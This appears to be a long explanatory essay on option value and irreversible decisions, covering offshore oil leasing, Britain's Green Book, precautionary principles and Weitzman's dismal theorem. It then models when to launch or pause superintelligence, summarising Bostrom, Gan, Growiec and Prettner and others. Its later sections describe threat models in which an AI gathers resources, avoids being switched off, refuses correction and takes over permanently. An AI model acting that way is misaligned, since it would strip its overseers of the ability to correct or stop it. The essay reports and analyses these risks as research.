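The example shows why the judges thought the calculation would be difficult. Interior would need to know the average damage, how uncertain the damage is, and how soon it will learn more. If the damage could be $60 million or $100 million instead, the average would be the same, but waiting would be worth only $17 million and Interior should lease now. With the original figures, Interior should also lease now if it would have to wait more than 23 years for the answer.

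It is also unclear when Interior gives up the option. Interior does not have to hold a sale it puts in the program, but if it leaves an area out, it normally cannot issue new leases there for five years. The court dismissed the center's claims under the National Environmental Policy Act as premature because, under its earlier rulings, the irreversible commitment comes when Interior issues a lease. But it also noted that companies and local governments make long-term plans around the program, which makes it harder to drop a sale later.

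Paddock and colleagues showed that a company holding a lease also holds an option to wait. The company has good reason to wait for higher oil prices, but much less reason to wait for information about damage that other people will bear. Selling a lease therefore transfers the option to an owner with different reasons to wait.

Interior's next program, for 2017 to 2022, discussed option value at greater length but still did not quantify its environmental component. The program left out the Arctic sales. The 2024 to 2029 program had only three sales, all in the Gulf. The D.C. Circuit upheld that program in *Healthy Gulf* in 2025 because the law requires reasoned decisions rather than perfect analysis.

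In July 2025 Congress then removed much of Interior's freedom to wait by requiring at least 30 lease sales in the Gulf by 2040 and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet by 2032. In November 2025 Interior proposed a new program with as many as 34 sales, 21 of them off Alaska.

### Britain's Green Book

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which British officials use to appraise spending and regulation, recommends real options analysis for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse. It emphasizes flexibility that designers can build into a project from the start, whereas the American guidance emphasizes the timing of a rule. It also warns that the method usually depends on estimated probabilities, which can give the results "spurious accuracy".

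The example of a sea wall shows how serious that problem is. Suppose a town can build a tall wall for £80 million, a low one for £50 million, or a low one with strong foundations for £58 million. If the sea later rises a lot, the town will have to replace the ordinary low wall with a tall one for another £80 million, but it could raise the wall with strong foundations for £30 million. The table shows the average total cost of each option, ignoring discounting.

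| Chance of a large rise | Tall wall | Low wall | Low wall with strong foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | £80 million | £58 million | £61 million |
| 50 percent | £80 million | £90 million | £73 million |
| 90 percent | £80 million | £122 million | £85 million |

The strong foundations are the best choice if the chance of a large rise is between 16 and 73 percent. The town needs only some confidence that the chance lies within that range, not an accurate probability. The Green Book calls such limits switching values, and officials must calculate them for the option they prefer. When probabilities are doubtful, calculating them would often be better than leaving out the analysis.

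Other parts of the guidance make permanent or extreme harm easier to miss. Officials normally appraise a regulation over ten years, which would exclude most of the value of preventing a permanent loss unless they agreed on a longer period with the Treasury. They should also consider rare disasters "proportionately", and the Treasury acknowledges that the usual ranges around an estimate often do not capture such disasters.

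### "Serious or irreversible damage"

The best-known international rule on irreversible harm is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under this principle, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. British ministers must take account of a similar precautionary principle when they make policy. Murray reports in *Could the revamped Treasury Green Book turbocharge green investment?* that the updated Green Book formally includes the government's environmental principles.

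The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle only partly overlaps with option value. Both favor protecting a habitat when the irreversible step is destroying it. But if protection requires a large sunk investment, option theory may favor waiting, while the Rio principle rules out uncertainty as a reason for delay. Limiting the principle to "cost-effective" measures reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, because a measure can be the cheapest way to prevent a harm that turns out not to exist. The principle also gives no guidance on how much to spend.

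### Sunstein's two principles

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, proposed more precise rules in a 2006 article, "Irreversible and Catastrophic". Under the first, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, if a loss would be irreversible and regulators are unsure how likely it is or when it would happen, they should be willing to pay for the ability to prevent it later. The principle applies option value to regulation and limits the payment to what that flexibility is worth.

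Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators pay special attention to the worst outcomes, even if they can't estimate the probabilities reliably. The mildest form only requires them to count the full expected loss, including the social breakdown that might follow a disaster. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. In the strongest form, regulators who can't assign probabilities choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein would use that form only in limited circumstances, because it could require enormous spending against remote dangers, and the spending might create worst cases of its own.

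Sunstein's 2008 paper "Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm" distinguishes two meanings of irreversibility. One is the loss of flexibility that Arrow and Fisher described. The other is the loss of something that money or substitutes cannot replace, such as a species. If scientists will never learn anything more about a species, option value gives no reason to protect it, but a person who cares about the species for its own sake still has one.

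Sunstein also raised the objection that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never get the afternoon back. A principle that covered every such loss would forbid everything, including regulation. Sunstein answered that the principle should apply only when the loss is also serious.

Seriousness is a matter of degree, and both sides of a dispute can usually claim serious harm. Opponents of a rule can point to sunk investment or to products that companies will never develop, as with genetically modified crops in Europe. A more useful test compares the cost of undoing each choice with what is at stake. In Pindyck's widget example, irreversibility justified delay only if that cost passed a certain threshold. A regulator could look for a similar threshold instead of arguing about whether a harm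 is irreversible.

### The dismal theorem

In a 2009 article on climate change, Martin Weitzman argued that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from an uncertain catastrophe has no upper limit. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

The argument depends on fat tails. A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they become more extreme. Suppose that future consumption will be e^(−z) times today's, so a larger z means a poorer future. With relative risk aversion of γ, an extra unit of consumption in that future is worth e^(γz) times as much as one today. If z follows a normal distribution with an average of μ and a standard deviation of s, the expected value of that extra unit is

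E[e^(γz)] = e^(γμ + γ²s²/2),

which is finite. But Weitzman assumed that people don't know s and have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this turns the normal distribution into one whose tail shrinks only as a power of z. Because e^(γz) grows faster than any power of z, the expected value becomes infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them solves the problem.

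A simpler example shows how this happens. With a γ of 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that consumption stays the same, a 9 percent chance that it halves, a 0.9 percent chance that it halves twice, and so on. On average, an extra dollar in the future is then worth 1.5 times as much as one today. If each further halving is a third as likely as the last, instead of a tenth, each worse outcome adds a third more to the average than the one before, so the sum grows without limit.

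Weitzman did not think society should spend an infinite amount. Some limit on the loss must exist, but the answer depends on where the analyst sets it. In the second case, a future dollar is worth 45 times as much as one today if the analyst leaves out anything worse than ten halvings, and 839 times as much if the cutoff is twenty. Data on ordinary years are little help in choosing the right limit, so Weitzman concluded that cost-benefit studies of climate change deserve less confidence than their precise results suggest.

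William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail must be very fat, and people must be so averse to risk that satisfaction falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Such people would give up almost everything they own to remove a minute chance of extinction from an asteroid, and real people don't behave like that. Nordhaus also found that a climate catastrophe occurred in his model only if the climate was very sensitive, the damage rose steeply, and governments failed to respond, all at once.

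Pindyck replied in a 2011 article that the infinite result comes mainly from assuming that the value of an extra dollar can rise without limit. Halving consumption ten times leaves about a thousandth of its present level, which nobody could live on, so calculations beyond that point have little meaning. He showed that, with any reasonable limit on this value, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Society also faces other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and cannot spend most of its income on preventing each of them. Pindyck still thought that a small chance of catastrophe could justify a strict climate policy, even without fat tails.

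These replies refute the claim of infinite loss, but Weitzman's practical warning still largely holds. If much of the expected loss comes from outcomes that nobody has observed, an analyst's choice of distribution may matter more than the data.

The dismal theorem applies even if society must decide today and will never learn more, in which case quasi-option value is zero, so it is not an argument about option value. Learning can weaken the theorem's case for early action. In the earlier protection example, enormous damage justifies acting early if there is even a tiny chance that late protection will fail, but if late protection always works, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the comparison. Nordhaus's point about governments responding in time is a claim that late protection is unlikely to fail. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue for early action therefore has to explain why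 society could not wait for a warning and then act.

### Why agencies seldom calculate option value

Agencies don't calculate option value mainly because they lack probabilities for future discoveries, a problem Fisher and Hanemann also faced in their study of wild corn. The ruling in the offshore oil case gives agencies little incentive to start, because they don't have to use a method until it is well established, and it won't become established unless they use it. A paragraph about the benefits of delay is probably also easier to defend in court than a number, since opponents can attack every assumption behind the number.

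Published estimates of option value are few and vary widely. The OECD describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered far less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year was worth more than three-quarters of the average amount people would pay. The value of learning was a reason to delay the cleanup.

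Agencies also fall short of good practice in more basic ways. Robinson argues in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that better official guidance alone will not overcome the barriers they face. An agency usually begins its analysis with a proposal it already wants to adopt, and a calculation in favor of waiting would be an obstacle to adopting it.

An agency can sometimes keep its options open without calculating what they are worth. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators of new technologies normally plan to review and update their rules as evidence arrives, but plan separately for extreme risks, because a review may come too late for those. Regular reviews cost money, and companies may hesitate to invest if they expect the rules to change.

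## How long to delay superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that would far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Launching it could be the least reversible decision anyone has made. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) give two reasons to expect such an AI to end up in charge. Firms and governments that kept slower human decision-makers would fall behind rivals that let AI decide, and an AI with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be permanent because AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's. If the AI's goals were wrong, nobody could correct them afterwards, so its developers could not learn by trial and error.

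The case for waiting is that it gives safety research time to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside an AI) and testing. Some of this work makes an AI safer, and some only reveals how safe it already is. Only the second kind is information in Arrow and Fisher's sense, but the simplest models of delay represent both as a single risk that falls over time.

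### State hazard and step hazard

Whether slowing down reduces the danger depends on where the danger comes from. State hazard builds up for as long as a technology of a given capability exists, while step hazard comes from each advance in capability, regardless of its speed. Gan credits the distinction to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and compares AI development to climbing a mountain, where each day spent high up adds state hazard and each stretch climbed adds step hazard.

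Suppose AI has four more levels to pass through. Each level has a state hazard of 1 percent a year, and each advance adds a step hazard of 2 percent. At one level a year, the hazards add up to 12 percent, which means an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. At one level every three years, they add up to 20 percent, and the chance is 18 percent, because the slower pace only adds eight more years of state hazard. Slowing down helps if safety research during the extra time lowers the hazards.

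Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technology as a whole usually makes an eventual catastrophe more likely. Let h(A) be the yearly state hazard at technology level A, and s(A) the speed at which society passes through that level. Society spends a time of 1/s(A) at each level, so the cumulative hazard is

X = ∫ h(A)/s(A) dA,

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Going faster reduces X, unless X is infinite and catastrophe is certain anyway. Stopping permanently at any level with some hazard also makes catastrophe certain.

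For step hazard, they let the yearly danger rise with speed to the power ζ, which gives

X = ∫ h(A) × s(A)^(ζ−1) dA.

If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the danger. If ζ is above 1, going faster is more dangerous, as when running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence. A complete stop avoids all later steps.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard may rise for a time and then fall. In their simulation, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

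These results have little bearing on delaying one dangerous technology while safety research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speeding up some technologies but not others can increase the risk of catastrophe. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the hazard in year t is the technology level divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as 1 + t to the power 1.5, catastrophe is certain. Superintelligence resembles this example if alignment research takes a certain amount of time however fast AI advances, and resembles the main model if alignment research can only advance along with AI.

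### The simplest timing rule

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a minimalist model that Binder published in 2021. A background hazard of m a year threatens humanity until the launch, and a successful launch ends it. The launch itself carries a one-off risk of catastrophe, p, which starts at p₀ and falls at rate k as safety research advances. If the launch happens at time t, the chance that all goes well is

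e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)).

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk by kp a year. But it also exposes humanity to the background hazard, which costs m(1 − p) a year, because only a launch that would have succeeded is a loss. Waiting is worthwhile as long as kp is greater than m(1 − p), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = m/(m + k).

The wait is ln(p₀/p*)/k years, or zero if the risk is already below p*. The table applies the rule to an initial risk of 30 percent that falls at 10 percent a year.

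| Background hazard | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent a year | 1 percent | 34 years |
| 1 percent a year | 9 percent | 12 years |
| 2.5 percent a year | 20 percent | 4 years |

If the background hazard were zero, society would lose nothing by waiting and should wait as long as the risk kept falling. The investor in McDonald and Siegel's model also loses nothing by waiting when a project pays its owner nothing until it is sold.

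The background hazard also depends on whose survival counts. The yearly risk of human extinction might be 0.1 percent, while a government that fears a nuclear attack might put the risk to itself at 1 percent. That government would launch superintelligence once the risk of doing so fell to 9 percent, although humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 1 percent. Binder concluded that a new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 12 to 8 percent could leave humanity in more danger, because the government would then go ahead.

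### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom takes the viewpoint of existing people, for whom the main background hazard is ordinary death. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure aging and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately.

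If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people longer lives on average whenever the risk is below

1 − 40/1,400,

which is 97 percent. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The limit depends heavily on the cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33 percent.

Launching later is usually better than either choice. Let m₀ be the death rate before the launch (1/40 a year), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the launch risk falls. Expected remaining life is then

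(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is life before the launch and the second is life after it. The total is highest when the launch risk reaches (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This is Binder's rule with a small correction for the risk of death that remains after a successful launch. The table gives the best delays from Bostrom's formula.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1 percent a year | 5 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
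|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | None | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20 percent | None | None | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 percent | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95 percent | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 10 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

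Both very fast and very slow safety progress shorten the optimal wait. When progress is fast, the risk soon falls so low that more waiting isn't worth the deaths that occur meanwhile, and when it is slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify them. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, a year's delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived the launch. In the last row, the wait starts to shrink only when progress is slower than 1 percent a year. If the risk is above 97 percent and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

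Waiting can be worth a great deal even from this viewpoint. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, launching immediately gives people 700 more years on average. Waiting 9.4 years gives them 910, although a fifth of them die before the launch. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent lengthens the best wait to 11.3 years, because distant benefits count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years.

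The assumed death rate makes these delays too short. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. In the model, 2.5 percent die every year from the start. That is a convenient way to give people 40 more years on average, but most people alive today are young enough that few of them will die in the next decade. At the actual death rate, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 19 years in the example above, compared with about 9 at 2.5 percent. The right wait is in between, because today's population will die at a rising rate as it ages.

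### Who counts

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay would postpone the benefits for most of them. If only humanity's survival matters and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the wait in the same example grows to about 38 years. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be justified if they make extinction less likely.

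Bostrom says that the 2026 paper considers only existing people and leaves the other viewpoint for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the paper's conclusions. Answering critics online, Bostrom said that he would not, all things considered, endorse concern for existing people alone, but sees it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views. He also argued that governments already come closer to serving their living citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever be born. Even if it describes how governments behave, this is weak support for ignoring extinction, because a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

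Häggström's second objection is that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. Many care about what happens after they die, and few would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone's death in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want an earlier cure for their parents. Häggström points out that this again counts only relatives who are already alive.

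The third objection is about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing the question. A higher estimate of the benefits would not answer it. Bostrom does acknowledge that existing people have different interests in the launch date. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and about 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

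### Other ways to live longer

The 97 percent limit comes from comparing superintelligence with a world in which people go on dying as they do now. Critics reply that medicine might extend life without superintelligence, perhaps with help from weaker AI. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer delay. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to delay the launch for 50 years, until the risk was minimal, because most people alive today could then expect to live that long.

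In the single-launch formula, cutting the death rate before the launch by nine-tenths lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 32. But Bostrom treats a medical breakthrough of this kind as a separate scenario and does not estimate how likely it is. Someone who thinks it fairly likely within a few decades should want a longer wait than the main results suggest. The possibility is also a reason to spend more on medical research, which would reduce deaths during any wait, whatever happens with AI.

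Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He nevertheless advises moving quickly toward the capability and then being prepared to slow down before full deployment. This advice comes from a more detailed model in which safety progress varies between phases.

### Not knowing how fast safety improves

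The best delay depends on the rate of safety progress, which is unknown. Gan notes that no one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Bostrom calculates the best delay for many different rates, which shows how much it depends on the rate, but a planner still has to choose a date without knowing which rate is right.

Binder's rule and Bostrom's single-launch model both fix the launch date in advance, so they leave out the value of learning how fast research reduces the risk, which is option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent, and there is a 90 percent chance that research will cut it by 1 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it will cut it by 10 percent a year. A planner who will never find out which rate is right should launch immediately, which gives people 700 more years on average. A planner who will find out in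 a year should wait until then, and launch if progress is slow or wait about eight more years if it is fast. This raises the average to 712 years.

The reasoning is the same as for the dam. Launching now would make the discovery useless, while waiting a year loses little. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a later model that includes safety tests, where the best plan is to choose the launch date based on the results. He adds that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them. Adner and Levinthal made a similar argument about managers who never cancel a failing project.

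Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, had already applied real options to a different decision, which is how much time and money an investor should spend on developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks). McDonald and Siegel assumed that a project's value changes in small steps. Gries and Naudé add sudden jumps, upward for technical breakthroughs and downward for backlashes. They find that the best investment depends on the size and frequency of the jumps, and that the project may be too expensive and slow for most private entrepreneurs. The best date for an investor can be far from the best date for society, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

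### When the benefit is money instead of years

Other economists have asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. The answer depends mainly on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

Suppose a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, about the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today. Suppose also that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or permanently multiply consumption by c without changing how long people live. If people survive, the satisfaction from a year of life, s, is 4 + ln c when γ is 1, and 5 − 1/c when γ is 2. Extinction brings zero satisfaction, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 4/s. The table also includes two other values of γ.

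| Consumption after a successful launch | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 52 percent | 37 percent | 18 percent | 11 percent |
| 100 times today's | 82 percent | 54 percent | 20 percent | 11 percent |
| Unlimited | 100 percent | 100 percent | 20 percent | 11 percent |

Enough wealth can justify almost any risk when γ is 1 or less, but when γ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth can justify at most a modest risk.

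Charles Jones studied this trade-off in a 2024 article, "The A.I. Dilemma". In his model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs, and society chooses how long to run it. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the model treats the danger as a pure step hazard, with ζ = 1. Under that assumption, society should stop at some level of technology, but how fast it gets there does not change the total risk.

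Growiec and Prettner conclude more cautiously that, at the level of risk aversion they consider realistic, society should pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might do better not to build such an AI at all if it cannot eliminate the risk. This conclusion can change only if satisfaction from consumption has no upper limit, and even then society should be willing to pay a lot for safety.

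They also count disasters that happen long after the launch. An AI might start with good goals but refuse correction when circumstances change or people discover a mistake. Let p₂ be the chance that the AI takes over once it exists, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that it cannot be corrected later. The chance of doom, if someone builds it, is

p₂p₃ + p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

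If each chance is one-half, this comes to 37.5 percent, a third of which is from the delayed kind of disaster. That is well above the table's 20 percent limit for a γ of 2. Growiec and Prettner usually quote 19 percent for the same even odds, because they also include a one-half chance that nobody builds the AI. Someone deciding whether to build it should use the 37.5 percent figure.

The gap between these limits and Bostrom's 97 percent comes largely from different assumptions about what people would gain. Jones also found that society should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raises incomes. Extra years of life seem to lose their value more slowly than extra money. Bostrom uses a coefficient of 0.26 for years of life, based on research in health economics. Applying it to the launch-or-never choice lowers the limit only from 97 to 93 percent.

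## When to pause and what a month of delay buys

The value of a short pause depends on when it starts, because a month of safety research may be worth much more at one stage of development than at another. In the simplest models of delay, by contrast, safety improves at a steady rate.

### Studying the finished system

Bostrom divides the wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI) into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody has built the system. Researchers can study weaker AI and develop theories, but they don't know what design the AGI will have, so progress is moderate. Phase 2 begins when developers could deploy AGI but hold it back. Researchers can then test the real system in confinement and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, then several years at roughly the Phase 1 rate. After that, he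 expects very slow progress, because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

Binder's rule shows why this favors a short pause. Under the rule, waiting is worthwhile as long as the launch risk is above m/(m + k), where m is the death rate and k is the rate at which the risk falls. The table sets m at Bostrom's figure of 2.5 percent a year and uses illustrative values of k.

| Time since AGI became possible | Rate at which the risk falls | Keep waiting if the risk is above |
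|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 200 percent a year | 1 percent |
| Next 12 months | 50 percent a year | 5 percent |
| Later years | 5 percent a year | 33 percent |

If the risk is 30 percent at the start of Phase 2, it falls to 18 percent after three months and 11 percent after fifteen. Waiting longer than that would lose more lives than it saved. On these figures, fifteen months is the best pause for any starting risk between about 13 and 90 percent.

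On the same figures, Bostrom would hurry through Phase 1. If research in that phase also lowers the risk by 5 percent a year, an extra year takes only about half a percentage point off the final 11 percent, while 2.5 percent of people die during that year. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would otherwise become possible in five years, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

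The advice to hurry depends on being able to pause later. If competition prevents a pause, developers will launch AGI at its starting risk, and a slower Phase 1 would be better if that risk is 50 percent. The advice to keep the pause short depends on the death rate. At today's actual rate of about 0.8 percent a year, the last threshold in the table falls from 33 to 14 percent. A system with a starting risk of 50 percent would still carry a risk of 18 percent after fifteen months, so waiting nearly six more years would be worthwhile. The early burst of safety progress is also a plausible guess that nobody can check before the system exists.

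### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. If governments ignore campaigners' warnings and no disaster follows, the campaigners lose credibility. Badly designed rules may produce paperwork that slows useful products and crowds out real safety work.

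Development may also move underground, to less cooperative countries, or into military programs exempt from the pause. Talk of a pause could convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify the race. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat, or accuse each other of cheating.

A pause could also do political and economic harm. It could cause a recession and make people more hostile to each other. Enforcing it might require controls that push society toward totalitarianism. Some campaigners could turn violent, and polarization could make careful policy impossible. AI companies might unite defensively and sideline safety researchers.

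A long pause also prolongs exposure to existing dangers that more advanced AI might reduce, including those from weaker AI. Meanwhile chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI may advance explosively when the pause ends. Bostrom calls this an overhang. In an extreme case, dangerous AI would eventually run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it. Or the pause might never end, because whoever is in charge on the planned end date may again prefer to wait.

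Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for safety work, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more of the dangers above, and a strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, so his list can help in designing a pause but can't show that pausing is a mistake.

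### Four ways to slow down

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. One of its main advocates is the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that, according to Axios' *First look*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four options for the United States:

- The government could order a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. Companies would use all their computing power to serve customers.
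- It could set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety work.
- It could let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- It could cap risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

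The group thinks a risk cap would be best if assessors did their job well, because it rewards companies for slowing down only when that makes AI safer. But it would be the hardest to prepare and the easiest for a company or government to abuse. The group admits that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

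### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan models these options during the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The laboratory in the model uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up research, so the second half of the capability gains comes in the last three months.

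Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model. The chance per month of irreversibly losing control of AI is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × s] × e^(−S).

Here F is the level of capability, s is the speed at which it rises, h is the state hazard per month, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research with the usual 5 percent of computing power reduces every later hazard by 8.3 percent. Using all computing power for safety, 20 times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast because extra computing power has diminishing returns.

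The regulator promises to keep to a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the combined hazard from three leading companies to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent per company. The deadline means that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan's model includes the rival only through this deadline, so the rival never reacts to what the laboratory does.

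### The value of a month

Suppose the laboratory stops advancing for a month and then carries on exactly as planned. Let A be the hazard still ahead, which is the sum of all the monthly hazards from now until the end. Let m be the knowledge gained during the month, and w the hazard of standing still. A month's research lowers every later hazard by a fraction of about m, which saves mA. Step hazard stops during the pause, but the current model remains dangerous, which costs w. The value of the month is therefore

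mA − w.

The next table applies this formula to Gan's full-speed scenario, with safety research continuing at its usual share during the pause. The figures are cumulative hazards, and the initial 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Month in which the pause begins | Hazard still ahead | Saved by a month of research | Hazard of standing still | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
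| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a month's pause turns negative at month 15.9. Between the start and month 17, the hazard still ahead falls by about half, leaving less risk for new knowledge to reduce, while pausing becomes nearly 80 times as dangerous. If the laboratory moves computing power from capability work to safety research during the pause, the value stays positive until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power for customers, the value turns negative at month 14.8.

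These dates assume that the laboratory keeps its newest model running during a pause. The AI Futures Project suggests withdrawing a model that misbehaves. If withdrawing it cut the hazard of pausing by more than about two-thirds, a pause would be worthwhile even in month 17.

### When to start a 12-month pause

If the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start and moves the computing it would have used for capabilities to safety research, knowledge grows by 0.186 a month and reaches 2.23. This multiplies all later hazard by e^(−2.23), or 0.11, reducing it from 1.39 to 0.15. The pause itself adds 0.01, for a total of 0.16. The chance of catastrophe is then 15 percent, compared with 75 percent without the pause.

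After the pause, the laboratory follows its original path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half.

Pausing later could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if knowledge about early models becomes less useful for later ones. Gan tests both possibilities.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that remains useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts immediately | Risk with the best start |
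|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

Starting the pause much later is better only in the last case, where it lowers the risk by just three percentage points. An early pause is hard to improve on because a full-speed laboratory accumulates a hazard of about 0.16 in its first 12 months, as much as the total hazard with an immediate pause. A pause at month 12 would therefore do no better than an immediate one, even if it made AI perfectly safe from then on.

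Bostrom favors a later pause largely because in his models all the danger from AI comes at launch, so developers lose nothing by building the system before they pause. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes during development. The choice between their models therefore depends on whether developers can safely contain a powerful system while they study it.

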